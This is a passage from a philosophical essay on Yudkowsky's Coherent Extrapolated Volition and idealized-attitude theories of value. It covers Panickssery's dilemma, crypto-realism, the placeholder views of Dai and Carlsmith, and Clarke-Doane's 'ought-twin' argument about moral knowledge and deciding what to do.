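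This defends the theory but gives no positive reason to accept it. Someone who learned that their extrapolated volition favored slavery might well conclude that the extrapolation had gone wrong. Yudkowsky could say that the person's standards for a good extrapolation are part of the function, so a result that violated those standards wouldn't count. But the person might still object to slavery even if the extrapolation met all of them.

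Like the AI's report about cows, the answers to Fred's moral questions come out of the extrapolation, so the AI can't put them in at the start. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2004 using the invented word "flongy". We can't find out what it means by asking how we would define it if we were flongier. But we can ask what we would mean by "wise" if we knew more and thought faster, and then ask what that wiser self would mean by it. The AI can therefore use a moral conclusion in a later round if the person reached it in an earlier one. For example, Fred might decide in the first round that he should listen to anyone his choices harm, and then consider what they say in the second.

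### Panickssery's dilemma

Many LessWrong readers accept some theory that idealized attitudes determine what is good. Arjun Panickssery argues in a post there that all such theories face a dilemma. If the idealized person has moral knowledge, the theory is circular, as the example of options *a* and *b* showed. If the person has only ordinary knowledge and good reasoning, the theory explains what they would want but not why anyone ought to act on it. Panickssery suspects that people turn to these theories because they find moral realism implausible but still want to talk as if it were true. He calls this "crypto-realism".

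Panickssery thinks CEV is already circular because "the people we wished we were" brings in values, but this seems mistaken. What Betty wishes she were like is a fact about Betty, and an AI can use it without deciding whether she is right to wish it. The objection that the result lacks authority is more serious.

One commenter replied that people already have reason to trust improved versions of themselves. For instance, nearly everyone expects to make better moral judgments after enough sleep. Panickssery answered that sleep cures tiredness, but that this doesn't show a rested person's judgments are objectively good. The commenter then argued that people who ought to care about some things ought also to care about what follows from them.

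Another participant questioned why consistency should have this special status. Most people think their moral views should be consistent, but they are at least as sure that nobody should torture their family. If a clever argument showed that they couldn't keep both convictions, many would sensibly give up some consistency. The first commenter agreed and suggested making only changes that the person endorses, starting with those that look safe from almost any point of view. An unchanged copy of the person could have a veto.

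Someone else denied that there was a gap, because "I ought to go" may mean the same as "going is right", and that may mean the same as a claim about extrapolated volition, which is simply true or false. Panickssery replied that rewording a claim doesn't give it authority.

None of these replies would persuade someone who didn't care about anything that went into their extrapolated volition. But Ruth cares about her father and sister, so if her extrapolated volition favors staying because of them, she has some reason to listen. Most of these theories aren't meant to provide a reason that binds people whatever they care about, and Yudkowsky claimed even less for CEV. He wrote in 2004 that it has "no moral authority" and that he wouldn't feel obliged to change his opinions to match it.

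The accusation of crypto-realism doesn't fit Yudkowsky, since Arbital openly claims to have rescued moral realism, in the sense that there is a fact about what is right. Which fact it is depends on the speaker's mind, so this is not robust realism. The accusation better fits people who deny that there are moral facts but say that reflection would make their moral views "better". We could ask them what they would say if, after perfect reflection, they came to approve of cruelty. If they would call this a mistake, they think idealized attitudes track something independent of them, whereas accepting that cruelty was good after all would mean they think those attitudes constitute value. They might also refuse both answers and support CEV as a plan that many people could agree to, in which case they shouldn't treat its results as the truth about morality.

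The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested to Carlsmith that theories of this kind could be a placeholder until people understand what morality is. Someone badly confused about mathematics might have done well to aim for what their idealized self would believe, even though few people now would say that such belief is what makes a mathematical claim true. On this view, idealized attitudes need to be reliable but need no authority of their own, which much weakens Panickssery's dilemma.

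Carlsmith once thought something similar. He reasoned that if there are moral facts and reflection leads to them, people who follow their idealized attitudes will get the right answer. If reflection doesn't lead to them, following those attitudes was still their best chance. If there are no moral facts, the idealized attitudes may be all there is to find. He has since become more doubtful, because he no longer thinks "idealize yourself" is one well-defined procedure. Dai has written that knowing the right way to reflect on values would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. Without that breakthrough, the placeholder is an instruction to reflect well that doesn't specify how.

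### Wanting to do what is right, whatever that is

Fred wanted the diamond, wherever it was. Some people similarly want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. For them, a moral fact can work just like the diamond's location.

Suppose Ruth values taking the post in Singapore at 4, staying in Cork at 0, and acting unfairly at −10, whatever unfairness turns out to be. She thinks there is a 30% chance that leaving would be unfair to her sister. By her own beliefs, leaving scores 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1, so she goes. If the AI knows that leaving is unfair and replaces her 30% with certainty, without changing her values, leaving scores 4 − 10 = −6, so she stays.

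A robust realist has no trouble with this, since the AI is only correcting a belief. If there are no facts about unfairness, Ruth is more like Alfred, who wanted his robot puppy to be happy, and the AI has to predict how she would react to learning that. On Yudkowsky's theory, the AI has to use ordinary facts and arguments to work out what Ruth would conclude about unfairness before it can put the answer into the calculation. This can work because Ruth already cares about her family and has views about what they owe one another. Someone who wanted only to do what was right, but had no views about what that was, would, like the obedient agent, give the AI nothing to extrapolate.

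In *The Moral Problem*, Smith objected that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and are not mainly moved by a desire to do what is right as such. He thought that someone who cared about these things only because it was right to do so would be making a fetish of morality. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, connects this with Williams's complaint that such a person has "one thought too many". Someone who sees a child drowning can decide what to do from ordinary facts, such as that the child will die without help and that a rescue is possible. They don't first have to check that a rescue would be good.

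Smith is right about the drowning child, but a general wish to do right is more useful to people whose other concerns are defective. A slave owner who cared nothing for his slaves might still have listened to an abolitionist because he didn't want to do wrong. Yudkowsky expects that some practice people now think harmless will one day seem as bad as slavery does today. If so, people who care only about what they already recognize as important may have less reason to look for that practice. An AI needs to know how strong the wish to do right is and whether the person would keep it on reflection, but it doesn't have to decide whether the wish is admirable.

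### Knowing what is right and deciding what to do

On Yudkowsky's theory, a valid moral argument may fail to persuade someone who understands it and isn't making a mistake, though many people think it should persuade anyone like that. An AI that cared only about paperclips could know that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway to get more metal. It wouldn't have reasoned badly, and it wouldn't disagree with us about what is right. Similarly, some people believe that eating meat is wrong but feel little urge to stop.

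Clarke-Doane argues that moral knowledge wouldn't settle what to do, even for someone who is easily moved by it. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. There is another property, which Clarke-Doane calls "ought-twin", that is much like ought, except that we ought-twin not to kill the one. Another community might use its own moral words for this property, and its beliefs about it could all be true. A visitor who knew everything about both properties would still have to decide whether to kill the one. She ought to do what she ought to do, but she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. A linguist could tell her which property her own word refers to, but that wouldn't help her decide.

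A realist might reply that ought is the more natural property, in the way that gold is a more natural category than yellow, shiny things. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use different words for "tasty". One word happens to match a more natural category, because the people who use it like foods containing a certain chemical element, but nobody would conclude that they have better taste.

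A harder objection to answer is that concluding what we ought to do simply is deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "deciding" means here. If it is another factual relation between knowledge and action, it has a twin too. If it is a commitment or intention, then something other than knowledge of a fact settles what to do. A realist may still find it absurd to take ought-twin seriously, since nobody has any reason to follow it. But this only repeats the realist's claim, because an advocate of ought-twin could say that nobody has any reason-twin to follow ought.

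Clarke-Doane doesn't deny that there are moral facts, and even thinks realism about them is easy to defend. The argument doesn't affect Ruth's calculation, because she already wants to avoid unfairness and has no interest in unfairness-twin. But the moral fact counts in her decision because she wants to avoid unfairness. The designers of Bostrom's AI would be in a similar position. By telling it to do what is right, and not what is right-twin, they would be acting on their own commitment. If asked to justify the instruction, they could reply that it was the right one to give, but that reply would rely on the same commitment.
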